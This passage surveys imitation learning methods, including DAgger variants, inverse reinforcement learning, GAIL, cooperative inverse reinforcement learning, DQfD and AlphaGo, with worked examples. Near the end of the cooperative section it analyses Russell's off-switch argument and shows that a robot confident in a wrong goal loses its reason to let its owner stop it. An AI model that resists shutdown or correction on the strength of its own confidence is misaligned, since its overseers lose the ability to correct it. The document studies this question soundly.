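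The third problem was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the program's guess at the previous letter as a hint. Without the hint, the program read 82 percent of letters correctly. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses, reached 85.5 percent. SEARN, an earlier method for predicting sequences, did about as well. The gain is small, probably because one wrong letter affects the next prediction less than one wrong turn affects a kart.

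### People are bad at steering when nothing moves

A planning program or an answer key can label any number of states correctly, but people find this difficult. In an experiment by Laskey and colleagues, ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then 40 more. Separately, each labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts by watching video at half speed and marking the right movement with a mouse. Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for those trained partly on the labels.

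The researchers then asked five of the students to label videos of their own demonstrations. The labels matched their original movements poorly, with a correlation of 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending it. Recovering from the robot's failures also required more complicated movements, such as backing up, which were harder to learn. This was a small pilot study of one task, but it suggests that DAgger can lose its advantage when the demonstrator is human.

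Sharing control causes a different problem. If control of the van switches at random between the driver and the learner, the steering seems to lag, and the driver may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) removed the random switching. A person watches the learner drive, takes over on seeing danger, steers back to safety, and hands back control. The dataset includes only what the person did while in full control.

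Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car, which had to weave between simulated parked cars. All the methods started from the same 10,000 examples. In the final tests, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's policy did neither. They warn that this was too little driving to be conclusive. HG-DAgger also needs a person who can spot danger and react in time, which rules out some tasks.

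### Letting the demonstrator make the mistakes

An untrained policy can damage a robot or injure someone before anyone takes over. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) collects data without running one. The demonstrator stays in control while a program adds random errors to their commands. If a driver holds the wheel straight and the program turns it two degrees left, the van drifts and the driver has to bring it back. The dataset records the driver's intended steering, so it includes examples of recovery.

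The errors caused by noise added to the demonstrator's actions need to resemble those the learner will make. DART trains a policy on the demonstrations so far, measures how its actions differ from the demonstrator's, and sets the size and direction of the noise to match. It then scales the noise to a guess of the finished policy's error. When a program taught a simulated humanoid to walk, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by 5 percent, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80 percent less than the demonstrator. When four people taught a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, DART performed an average of 62 percent better than cloning. Its theory assumes that noise doesn't change how the demonstrator behaves, but a person might act differently when the controls don't respond as expected.

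### Asking only when unsure

DAgger requires the demonstrator to label every state, even when many are nearly identical images of an empty straight road. *DADAgger* (Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash, 2023) reduces the number of labels needed by running the same network several times on each state, with different parts switched off at random. If the outputs vary widely, the state is probably unfamiliar, and the program requests a label from the demonstrator.

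In a simulated car race, labelling the 20 percent of states where the learner was most uncertain was enough for a successful lap in all five training runs, compared with only two when the 20 percent was chosen at random. On a simulated running robot, the method matched DAgger with 10 percent of the labels, though neither matched the demonstrator. The method reduces labelling but not danger, because the learner still has to act just as often. The learner can also be confident in a wrong action, in which case the state goes unlabelled and the learner may repeat the mistake.

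Kelly and colleagues used a similar measure of uncertainty, based on disagreement among several networks. They set a warning threshold from the uncertainty recorded at the later human takeovers. In simulation, the policy collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started above that threshold as when it started below. They proposed that a car could use this signal to hand over to a more cautious controller.

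### Stopping instead of guessing

If nobody is available to answer, the learner could stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that trains in one environment and then has to work in another, such as a car that learns on dry roads and then has to drive on snow. It has full demonstrations from the first environment, but from the second it has only recordings of the states the demonstrator visited, like dashcam video with no record of the steering. They want a policy that rarely stops in the familiar environment and, in the new one, performs almost as well as the demonstrator until it stops.

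In the simplest version, the program considers every policy that fits the demonstrations exactly. It runs one of them and uses a few others as validators. These policies all agree on the training data, but they may differ in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover, such as snow. The program stops as soon as any validator would act differently from the running policy, because the demonstrations no longer determine what to do.

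A few validators are enough. Suppose the demonstrator's policy and 99 validators are random draws from the same pool. By symmetry, the chance that the demonstrator's policy would disagree with the running policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 100. Otherwise, the program stops no later than its first departure from the demonstrator. The real demonstrator is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that some way of choosing validators works on average, whichever policy in the pool is the demonstrator's.

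The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task if the total possible cost stays fixed. But the guarantee covers only costs incurred before the policy stops, so it assumes that stopping is safe, which is reasonable for a robot arm above a table but much less so for a car in the fast lane.

### Takeovers in recent robots and cars

Several recent robot systems learn from takeovers without a reward. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, noticed that people who take over usually try to finish the job from wherever the robot got stuck. They instead asked operators to move the robot back to a familiar position, complete the current step, and then end the attempt. Moving back undoes progress, so a method that accepts only the best possible actions would exclude it. But it is often easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, and it lets the robot try again.

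Retrying failed stages can make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. Suppose the robot in the earlier ten-stage example could undo each failure and try once more with the same chance of success. It would then complete each stage 99 percent of the time and the whole task about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰), instead of 35 percent.

With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' two-armed robot hung a shirt on a hanger and put it on a rack in 78.3 percent of 60 attempts. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75 percent on a similar task with about 89 hours of ordinary demonstrations. The robots and setups differed, so this comparison is approximate. On Hu and colleagues' robot, the new procedure also outperformed HG-DAgger-style takeovers.

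When an operator takes control of a robot hand, the switch from the robot's commands to the operator's may make the hand jerk and drop what it is holding. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) blended the two sets of commands in *Hand-in-the-Loop* and had 87.5 percent fewer failed grasps than with a direct switch.

The timing of a takeover matters more for cars. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, retrained a driving model on 11,162 takeovers recorded by vehicles in three Chinese cities. The model plans six seconds ahead. If the driver takes over after the first two seconds of a six-second stretch, the recording contains two seconds of the car's mistake and four seconds of correction. A model that copies the whole stretch learns to make the mistake and correct it late. Some drivers also take over when the car is doing nothing wrong.

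Ren and colleagues therefore made versions of each correction that began up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and added variations on the car's own plans. A second network scored them all, and the program replaced the recorded driving only when an alternative scored clearly higher. They tested the results on 587 difficult scenes rebuilt from real logs. The original model succeeded in 70.87 percent of them. Copying the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30 percent, but made the model slightly worse when other cars cut in. Using the adjusted targets raised the success rate to 81.60 percent. The other traffic repeated its recorded movements whatever the car did, so the improvement on a real road could differ.

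Even a computer demonstrator can give bad corrections. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) tested a program often used as the expert in driving simulators. In about 30 percent of the states recorded before a collision, following the program's plan would still have led to a crash. It usually braked along its planned route, even when there was no longer room to stop. The researchers let it consider swerving as well, and limited it to what the learner's camera could see, because a learner can't learn to brake for a pedestrian it can't see. After training on the improved corrections, a driving model's success rate in unfamiliar simulated scenes rose from 55 to 66 percent.

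## The view that the machine should infer what people want

Corrections show a learner what to do in the states it reaches, but someone may have to collect them again when circumstances change. Suppose a woman drives to work over the same bridge every day. If the bridge closes, she will take another road, because she wants to get to work. A policy cloned from her trips has only learned to turn towards the bridge. On the third view, the machine should work out what she wants, express it as a reward function, and plan its own route.

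Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If so, the reward function is also the natural thing to learn from a demonstration. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this transferability with a change in how reliably actions work. On an icy road a van needs different steering, so the old policy may be useless, but staying in the lane is still good and hitting things is still bad.

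A reward can also be much shorter than a policy. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) makes this point about finding routes. In a town with 1,000 road segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a reward table that scores every turn has 3,000 entries and works for any destination. A policy table that marks whether to take each turn needs a separate version for each of the 1,000 destinations, or 3 million entries in total.

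However, the machine needs some way to plan. It must have either a model of how the world responds to its actions, such as a road map, or the chance to try things out, neither of which behaviour cloning requires.

### Which rewards would explain the behaviour?

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour and looks for a reward that would make it the best policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the best policy given a reward. Barnes and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kálmán, who posed it for control systems in 1964. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out exactly which rewards would make the demonstrator's policy the best one when the whole policy is known.

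Let V(s) be the total reward that the demonstrator's policy π collects from state s onwards, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. If the reward depends only on the state, π is optimal when this holds for every state s and every other action a:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This means that the demonstrator's action leads, on average, to situations at least as good as any alternative would. V is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality, and standard software can solve large sets of such inequalities.

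Too many rewards satisfy this condition. Suppose a van driver reaches a fork with a depot on the left and a beach on the right, where the trip ends either way, and always goes to the depot. The condition requires only that the depot be worth at least as much as the beach. Rewards of 5 for the depot and 2 for the beach fit, but so do 0 and 0, which would make every policy optimal. Ng and Russell chose the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they also added a penalty for complicated rewards. These are sensible ways to break ties, but they aren't guaranteed to find the person's actual goal.

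### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the demonstrator without settling which reward is right. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s) = w · φ(s)

The features φ are known and the weights w are not. A policy's value then depends only on its average feature totals, μ(π):

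J(π) = w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₁) + γφ(s₂) + γ²φ(s₃) + …]

The number γ is slightly less than 1 and makes later steps count for a little less.

Suppose the only features are minutes in the right-hand lane and number of collisions, and the demonstrator averages 40 minutes and no collisions. A learner with the same averages earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, whether a minute in that lane adds one point or ten and whether a collision subtracts 50 points or 5,000. More generally, if the learner's averages are within ε of the demonstrator's, the two policies' values differ by at most ε for every w of length 1 or less.

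The method for matching the totals goes like this:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its totals, and return to step 2.

This produces a list of policies. The machine can pick one at random before each drive, with probabilities that make its average totals match the demonstrator's, or a person can choose one from the list. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a close match grows roughly as k log k, where k is the number of features, and doesn't depend on the number of states. But the guarantee weakens if the features leave out something the demonstrator cares about.

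Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, where moves went wrong 30 percent of the time and only a few regions carried any reward. The method needed far fewer demonstrations than three simple copying methods to come close to the demonstrator's performance. The test somewhat favored the method by giving it an exact model of how moves worked.

The second test was a motorway simulator. The car travelled at a fixed speed, faster than the other traffic, so avoiding a collision sometimes meant leaving the road. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the learned driving looked like the demonstrator's in all five. Inference of this kind reproduces the demonstrator's goal, even a terrible one. When the demonstrator avoided other cars, the chosen policy came from a reward with a weight of −0.077 on collisions. When the demonstrator hit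 as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.234, and the learned policy spent 13 percent of its time in collisions, compared with the demonstrator's 12 percent.

Later work applied these ideas to real machines. Lecture slides by Ge, also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list four-legged robot walking and autonomous helicopter flight among the control problems that learning from expert demonstrations helped to solve. The helicopter, a radio-controlled model at Stanford, performed aerobatics that human pilots had demonstrated.

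### The commuter who sometimes takes the slow road

People are too inconsistent for us to assume that their behaviour is always optimal. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 80 of 100 days and route B on the other 20. If she always took the better route, the two routes would have to be exactly equal, and the 80–20 split would not be evidence that she prefers A.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people usually choose better routes but sometimes choose worse ones. When actions have predictable results, the probability of a whole path τ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward:

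P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^R over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the commuter, Z cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

P(A) / P(B) = e^(R(A) − R(B)) = 80/20 = 4

So R(A) − R(B) = ln 4, or about 1.39. If she had split her days evenly, the gap would be 0, and if she had taken A on 99 days, it would be about 4.6. This gap measures how much better A is relative to how erratic her choices are, so it has no natural unit such as minutes or pounds.

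Now suppose A takes 20 minutes and B takes 30, and that time is the only thing she cares about. The ten minutes she saves are then worth 1.39, or about 0.139 a minute. If roadworks add 20 minutes to A, it becomes ten minutes slower than B, and the model predicts that she will take A on only 20 days in 100. A policy that had copied her old choices would still take A on 80. The example shows the advantage of inferring rewards, but the prediction depends on having the right feature and would be wrong if she takes A for the view.

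A program can find the 0.139 by matching totals, as Abbeel and Ng did. It starts by giving minutes a weight of zero, so it predicts an even split and an average trip of 25 minutes. Her real average is 22 minutes (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 30), so the program increases the penalty on each minute and tries again. It calculates each adjustment by subtracting the model's feature totals from the demonstrator's, and stops when the totals match.

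Many mixtures of paths can produce the same totals. The exponential formula gives the mixture with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, so it favors no path more than is needed to match the totals. A rival approach applied the exponential rule to each turn separately. Ziebart and colleagues use an example to show how this can go wrong. Three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them share their first road. Applying the rule turn by turn gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, whereas applying it to whole paths gives each route a third.

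The formula needs a change when actions have random results. Suppose one road crosses a drawbridge that opens at unpredictable times. Trips along it vary more, so a method that maximises the entropy of the whole trip will favour that road just because it is unpredictable. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the modern version avoids this by using *causal entropy*, which counts only the randomness in the person's choices. They call this version the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning instead assigns a probability to every reward that might explain the behaviour, but as of 2022 researchers had made it work only on fairly simple problems.

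Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, too many for a program to list every route. The general method therefore works backwards from the destination, adding up e^R over all the ways to continue from each junction. These sums give the probability of each turn, and a second pass forwards gives the expected use of each road. For the taxis, the researchers also saved time by considering only reasonably good routes.

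They described each route with 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns, and tested the model on 7,403 unseen trips. Its most likely route matched 78.8 percent of the distance the driver took, compared with 72.4 percent for a fastest-route model. It matched at least 90 percent of the distance on 53 percent of trips, compared with 43 percent for the fastest-route model. The best turn-by-turn model was only about two points behind on that second measure, so most of the gain came from learning drivers' preferences rather than from the choice of model. The model could also predict a driver's destination from the first part of a trip, which a plain list of route recommendations could not do.

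### Imitation as a game against a classifier

Inferring a reward is slow because the program has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem each time it adjusts its guess. It is also indirect if the aim is only to imitate. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what policy results from inferring a reward and then training on it, and found a way to learn that policy directly.

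Let ρ_π(s, a) be how often policy π visits state s and takes action a there, with later steps counting for slightly less. Any policy's total reward is then the sum of ρ_π(s, a) R(s, a) over all states and actions. Maximum-causal-entropy inference looks for the reward that makes the demonstrator look best compared with the strongest competitor. Apart from the entropy bonus H, the demonstrator's lead over a policy π is

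Σ (ρ_E(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a)) R(s, a)

where ρ_E is the demonstrator's version of ρ. Suppose R can be any function at all. If the demonstrator visits some state more often than the learner does, raising the reward there increases the lead, and there is no limit to how far it can rise. The only policy that leaves no such opening has ρ_π = ρ_E everywhere. So inferring an unrestricted reward and then training on it just reproduces the demonstrator's visits. If R can only be a weighted sum of features, the same argument leads back to Abbeel and Ng's matching of totals.

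Exact matching is a bad idea in practice. A few recordings miss most of the states the demonstrator might have visited, and the learner would have to avoid all of those. Ho and Ermon therefore used a softer measure of the difference, which turns the problem into a game between the policy and a classifier D:

min over π, max over D: E_π[log D(s, a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

D(s, a) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner rather than the demonstrator. E_π averages over the learner's pairs and E_E over the demonstrator's. λ sets how much the game rewards variety in the policy's actions. The name, GAIL for short, comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones.

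In each round, the policy acts in the environment, the classifier trains on the new behaviour alongside the demonstrations, and the policy takes a small reinforcement learning step with −log D as its reward. Suppose the learner's van spends 10 percent of its time on the verge and the demonstrator's spends 1 percent. In a simplified version where the classifier uses only position, its best possible outputs are 10/11 (0.91) for the verge and 90/189 (0.48) for the lane. The rewards are therefore 0.10 on the verge and 0.74 in the lane, so the next step pushes the van back towards the lane. Unlike DAgger, this method doesn't need anyone to label the steering on the verge.

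This is why GAIL can work with few demonstrations. Unlike a cloned policy, it learns that a state just outside the recordings is unusual, and it finds actions that lead back to the recorded ones by trial and error. Ho and Ermon report that it beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical control tasks, with various amounts of demonstration data. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) also describes it as needing less data than cloning.

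But it needs more practice in exchange for fewer demonstrations. The learner has to act in the environment every round, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real van. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) aimed to reduce that practice. Training can also be unstable, as Barnes and colleagues note. This can happen when the classifier becomes too accurate. If it identifies all of the learner's behavior with near certainty, D is close to 1 everywhere and the reward −log D is close to 0 everywhere, so the policy gets almost no information about how to improve.

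When the game does succeed, it leaves no useful reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, notes that the classifier ends up giving 0.5 in all cases, because it can no longer tell the machine's behavior from the demonstrator's. Every action then earns the same reward, so the machine cannot use that reward to plan a new route when the bridge closes, and GAIL loses the portability that motivated this view.

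Fu, Luo and Levine tried to get it back with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, or AIRL, in 2018. They kept the game but built the learner's own action probabilities into the classifier:

D = π(a | s) / (e^f + π(a | s))

Only f has to be learned. When D reaches 0.5, e^f must equal π(a | s), which by then matches the demonstrator's policy. So f settles at the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities instead of becoming constant. For the commuter, f is ln 0.8 for route A and ln 0.2 for route B, and the difference is again ln 4.

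That alone would only describe her habits, so AIRL also splits f into two parts, g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The part with h is the harmless kind of shaping bonus, which cancels out over a trip and can absorb hints about how to reach the goal. This leaves g as an estimate of how good each state is in itself, the part that might carry over to a new environment. Gleave and Toyer list AIRL among the methods that have scaled to simulated robots with continuous movements.

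### Route preferences in Google Maps

The Google Maps study by Barnes and colleagues is, to its researchers' knowledge, the largest published test of reward inference on real behaviour. Travellers weigh time against hills, road surface, safety and scenery. Google already had a hand-tuned formula that added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. Barnes and colleagues tried to learn a better formula from trips people made with navigation switched on. They used about 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, on a world road network with about 200 million states.

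They wanted a reward rather than a policy because Google can compute the reward of every road segment once, store the results, and use a fast search to find the best route for each request. A learned policy would have to run again at every turn of every requested route.

Their method, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, is a compromise between two older ones. It considers all possible paths for the first few steps, as Ziebart and colleagues did, and only the best path to the destination after that. A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 percent faster than considering all paths throughout. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, looking closely at nearby roads and roughly at the rest. Considering all paths throughout also became unstable when the learned penalty for some roads approached zero, because driving in circles then adds almost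 no penalty and the endless looping routes add up.

For driving worldwide, the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the traveller's route 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent for the hand-tuned formula and 38.9 percent for the fastest route. Barnes and colleagues report a relative improvement of 15.9 percent over the hand-tuned formula, which is about seven percentage points in absolute terms. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they tested in nine cities, the share of exact matches rose from 44.8 to 55.6 percent. Training the final global model was spread over many machines and took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor.

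This is good evidence that reward inference can work at scale and beat careful hand-tuning, but weaker evidence that rewards are short and portable. The best model had 360 million parameters, mostly a separate one for each piece of road. In the nine test cities, a reward with only general features, such as speed limit and road type, reached 45.5 percent for driving, compared with 50.3 percent for the full model. Rewards learned in one region also did worse in others.

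In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate, which was never closed. The model compensated by giving that stretch of road a large bonus. This improved the routes, but the bonus corrects a map error rather than reflecting what drivers prefer, and it would be harmful if someone closed the gate. People who drive with navigation on also often follow its suggestions, so some of the inferred "preferences" may be the app's own earlier advice.

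### A goal that only the person knows

All these methods treat the demonstrator as someone who is simply doing a task while a machine watches. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) objected to this on two grounds. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for that person, not to get coffee for itself. Second, people who know they are teaching behave differently from people who are only trying to finish a task.

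They therefore described the situation as a two-player game with a human and a robot. Both act in the same world and receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the human's action, the robot's action and θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot can do well only by learning more about θ, and the human does well by helping it learn.

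Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best way for a person to act when working alone may not be the best way to act in this game. For example, suppose a man hates motorways, but today's quickest route doesn't go near one. If he takes it, his self-driving car learns nothing about his dislike of motorways. If he instead takes a route that is five minutes longer, and drives past a motorway entrance that would have saved him time, the car gets a strong hint of it. If that hint improves each of his next 200 commutes by an amount he values at two minutes, he loses five minutes today and gains the equivalent of 400 later.

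*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found this sort of teaching in a simulated kitchen, where a robot had to work out which recipe a person wanted. In one case the person's best move was to wait. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here picking up an ingredient was more likely to make the robot guess the wrong recipe. A robot that assumed the person was cooking alone would misread the pause. According to the paper, its methods are still far from handling the real world, which has many continuous quantities.

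Stuart Russell, who worked on both the original inverse problem and the cooperative version, also argues that a machine unsure of the goal has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. If it acts at once, the average result is +2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it proposes the action and waits, an owner who knows which case is true will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The average is then 0.6 × 10, or +6, so the robot does best for its owner by leaving the decision to her.

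In general, if U is the unknown value of the action, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who always decides correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do by itself. The robot doesn't need a separate rule about obedience, because it learns something about what its owner wants from being stopped.

The argument holds only if the owner is a fairly good judge and the robot is unsure whether the action is good. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10p, which beats acting at once only when p is below 40 percent. If the robot is 99 percent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10p, so it has a reason to defer only if she makes mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. A robot that becomes confident in the wrong goal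 therefore loses its reason to defer when it most needs correction.

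## The view that demonstrations are a starting point for trial and error

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to work out the reward. In the fourth view, somebody has already defined the reward, and demonstrations help the learner find behaviour that earns it. The learner then improves by trial and error.

Suppose a robot has to make 20 choices in a row, with four options each time, and scores a point only if all 20 are right. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in 1.1 trillion attempts (4²⁰), or once every 35,000 years at one attempt per second. All the other attempts score zero, so a reinforcement learning algorithm has no way to identify the ones that came close. Researchers call this the exploration problem.

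Now suppose the robot first learns to copy a person and makes the right choice 90 percent of the time. It will get all 20 choices right in about 12 percent of its attempts (0.9²⁰), so it can start comparing its successes with its failures. If practice then raises its accuracy to 99 percent, it will complete the task 82 percent of the time. Demonstrations that aren't especially good can still work if they make success common enough for the robot to learn from.

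A good start also matters when failures can do serious damage. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* that reinforcement learning typically performs very poorly for millions of steps before it learns to do well. That is acceptable in a simulator but not in a working data centre. Many real systems have no accurate simulator, but their owners have records of how people or older programs ran them.

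### Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations

Hester and colleagues' method, DQfD, extends a program called DQN that learned to play Atari video games from the screen. Both learn a function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent then usually picks the action with the highest Q. Correct values have to agree with each other from one step to the next:

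Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

DQfD begins with a pre-training phase of 750,000 updates, during which the agent doesn't play at all. The program draws small batches of steps from recordings of a person playing, including the rewards the person received, and adjusts the network to reduce the sum of four losses:

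1. The one-step loss is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′).
2. The ten-step loss is similar, but adds up ten recorded rewards before relying on an estimate. This carries information about a late reward back to earlier states more quickly.
3. The margin loss pushes the value of the person's action above the values of all other actions.
4. A small penalty on large network weights discourages the network from simply memorising the recordings.

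The margin loss is needed because the recordings contain no information about actions the person never took. Suppose the person always turned left at a certain junction, and the network gives turning left a value of 5. The person never turned right, so the value of turning right is whatever the network outputs, say 6. The agent would then turn right. The one-step loss would also use this 6 as the value of reaching the junction, and the error would spread to earlier states.

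The margin loss for a state is

J_E = max over a of [ Q(s, a) + m(a) ] − Q(s, a_E)

The person's action is a_E, and the margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. At the junction, J_E is 6.8 − 5 = 1.8. Training lowers the value of turning right and raises the value of turning left until left leads by at least 0.8 and the loss is zero. The agent therefore begins by imitating the person and can later correct its values from experience.

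Once the agent starts playing, the program stores its steps in a memory alongside the demonstrations and trains on a mixture of both. When the memory is full, new steps overwrite the agent's oldest ones but never the demonstrations. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrated steps, so the agent learns from its own steps only through rewards.

The program draws a step for training more often if the network predicts the step's value badly, and it gives demonstrated steps extra priority. With Hester and colleagues' settings, the program draws a demonstrated step about 16 times as often as one of the agent's own when the network predicts the value of both perfectly. On the hardest games, the share of demonstrated steps grew during training, as the agent reached new screens where the person's moves became useful.

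To test DQfD, a person demonstrated each of 42 Atari games between three and 12 times. Over the first million steps, DQfD scored higher than a similar learner without demonstrations on 41 of the games, and that learner needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best score on 14 games, while pure cloning did worse than the person on every game. In 2017, DQfD's scores on 11 games were higher than any comparable published result. These games included *Pitfall*, where earlier methods had never scored above zero, although DQfD averaged only 51 points. Keeping the demonstrations permanently and using the margin loss both seem to have mattered, because a simpler method that only filled the memory with demonstrations at the start did much worse on the two games Hester and colleagues used for comparison.

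### Other ways to combine imitation and reward

The simplest alternative is to clone a policy and continue training it with reinforcement learning. But a few bad updates can ruin a working policy. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *RL-100* that performance often collapses when updates are too aggressive and take the policy into unfamiliar states.

Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy π_ref, such as the cloned one. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, give the standard result for what the best policy then looks like:

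π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · e^(A(s, a)/β)

A is the action's *advantage*, meaning how much better it is than what the reference policy does on average in that state. β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a cloned van takes the usual road 90 percent of the time and a short cut 10 percent of the time, and the short cut is worth one point more. The new policy takes the short cut 23 percent of the time with β = 1 and 86 percent of the time with β = 0.25. If the cloned van never takes the short cut, the new policy won't either, however many points the short cut is worth. Developers of language models use a similar penalty when they apply reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

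Developers can also keep demonstrations in the training data throughout, as DQfD does. Most recent systems combine two or more of these approaches.

### AlphaGo, with and without human games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from a cloned policy. Its designers first trained a network to predict 30 million moves by expert players. They then used reinforcement learning to improve it in games against itself and combined it with a search that looked ahead through possible moves.

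A year later, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with random moves and learned entirely by playing itself. It won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee, so the human games turned out to be unnecessary.

This worked because Go has several convenient features. The program can use the rules to work out exactly what the board will look like after any move, so it can practise millions of games at no risk and search ahead accurately. The winner is always clear, so the reward is exactly what the designers want. One player wins even when both play at random, so the program gets a reward from its first game, unlike the robot that has to make 20 correct choices first. Its opponent also improves as it does. The search finds better moves than the network would choose by itself, and the network then learns to predict those moves, so in a sense AlphaGo Zero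 imitated demonstrations that it produced itself.

### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, think this approach can extend far beyond games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can produce competence in many subjects but probably not superhuman ability in the most important ones. They say AI developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. Human data also lacks the theorems and technologies that nobody has discovered yet.

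Imitators can also inherit mistaken ways of thinking. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the actions of spirits. People had to make predictions and test them against the world to correct such mistakes, and Silver and Sutton think AI systems will have to do the same.

Supporters of this view cite AlphaProof as their main recent example. This DeepMind program reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more, about 1,000 times as many, by working with a program that checks proofs.

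But a proof checker, like the rules of Go, provides fast and exact feedback. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning did not extend from such closed problems to the real world, where goals are many and hard to define. They expect this to change as AI agents gain more ways to act and to observe the results. Their essay is a forecast and contains no new experiments, so it should carry less weight than the examples it cites.

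Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, with an even more ambitious aim. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin of Sequoia, an investor in the company, describe a learner that will discover everything from its own experience, with no pre-training. Such a learner would have to solve the exploration problem without demonstrations.

### π∗0.6: practice on laundry and coffee

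Robots are a harder test than Go because they can't practise cheaply. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence and a successor to π0.5. Its general training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. Amin and colleagues then taught it individual tasks in the following way:

1. Fine-tune the model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task, with a human operator taking over in some attempts to correct mistakes.
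3. Have people label each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Train a second network to predict how many steps remain until success, with a very bad value for attempts that fail.
5. Use those predictions to label each action as good or bad, and retrain the model on all the data with these labels included.

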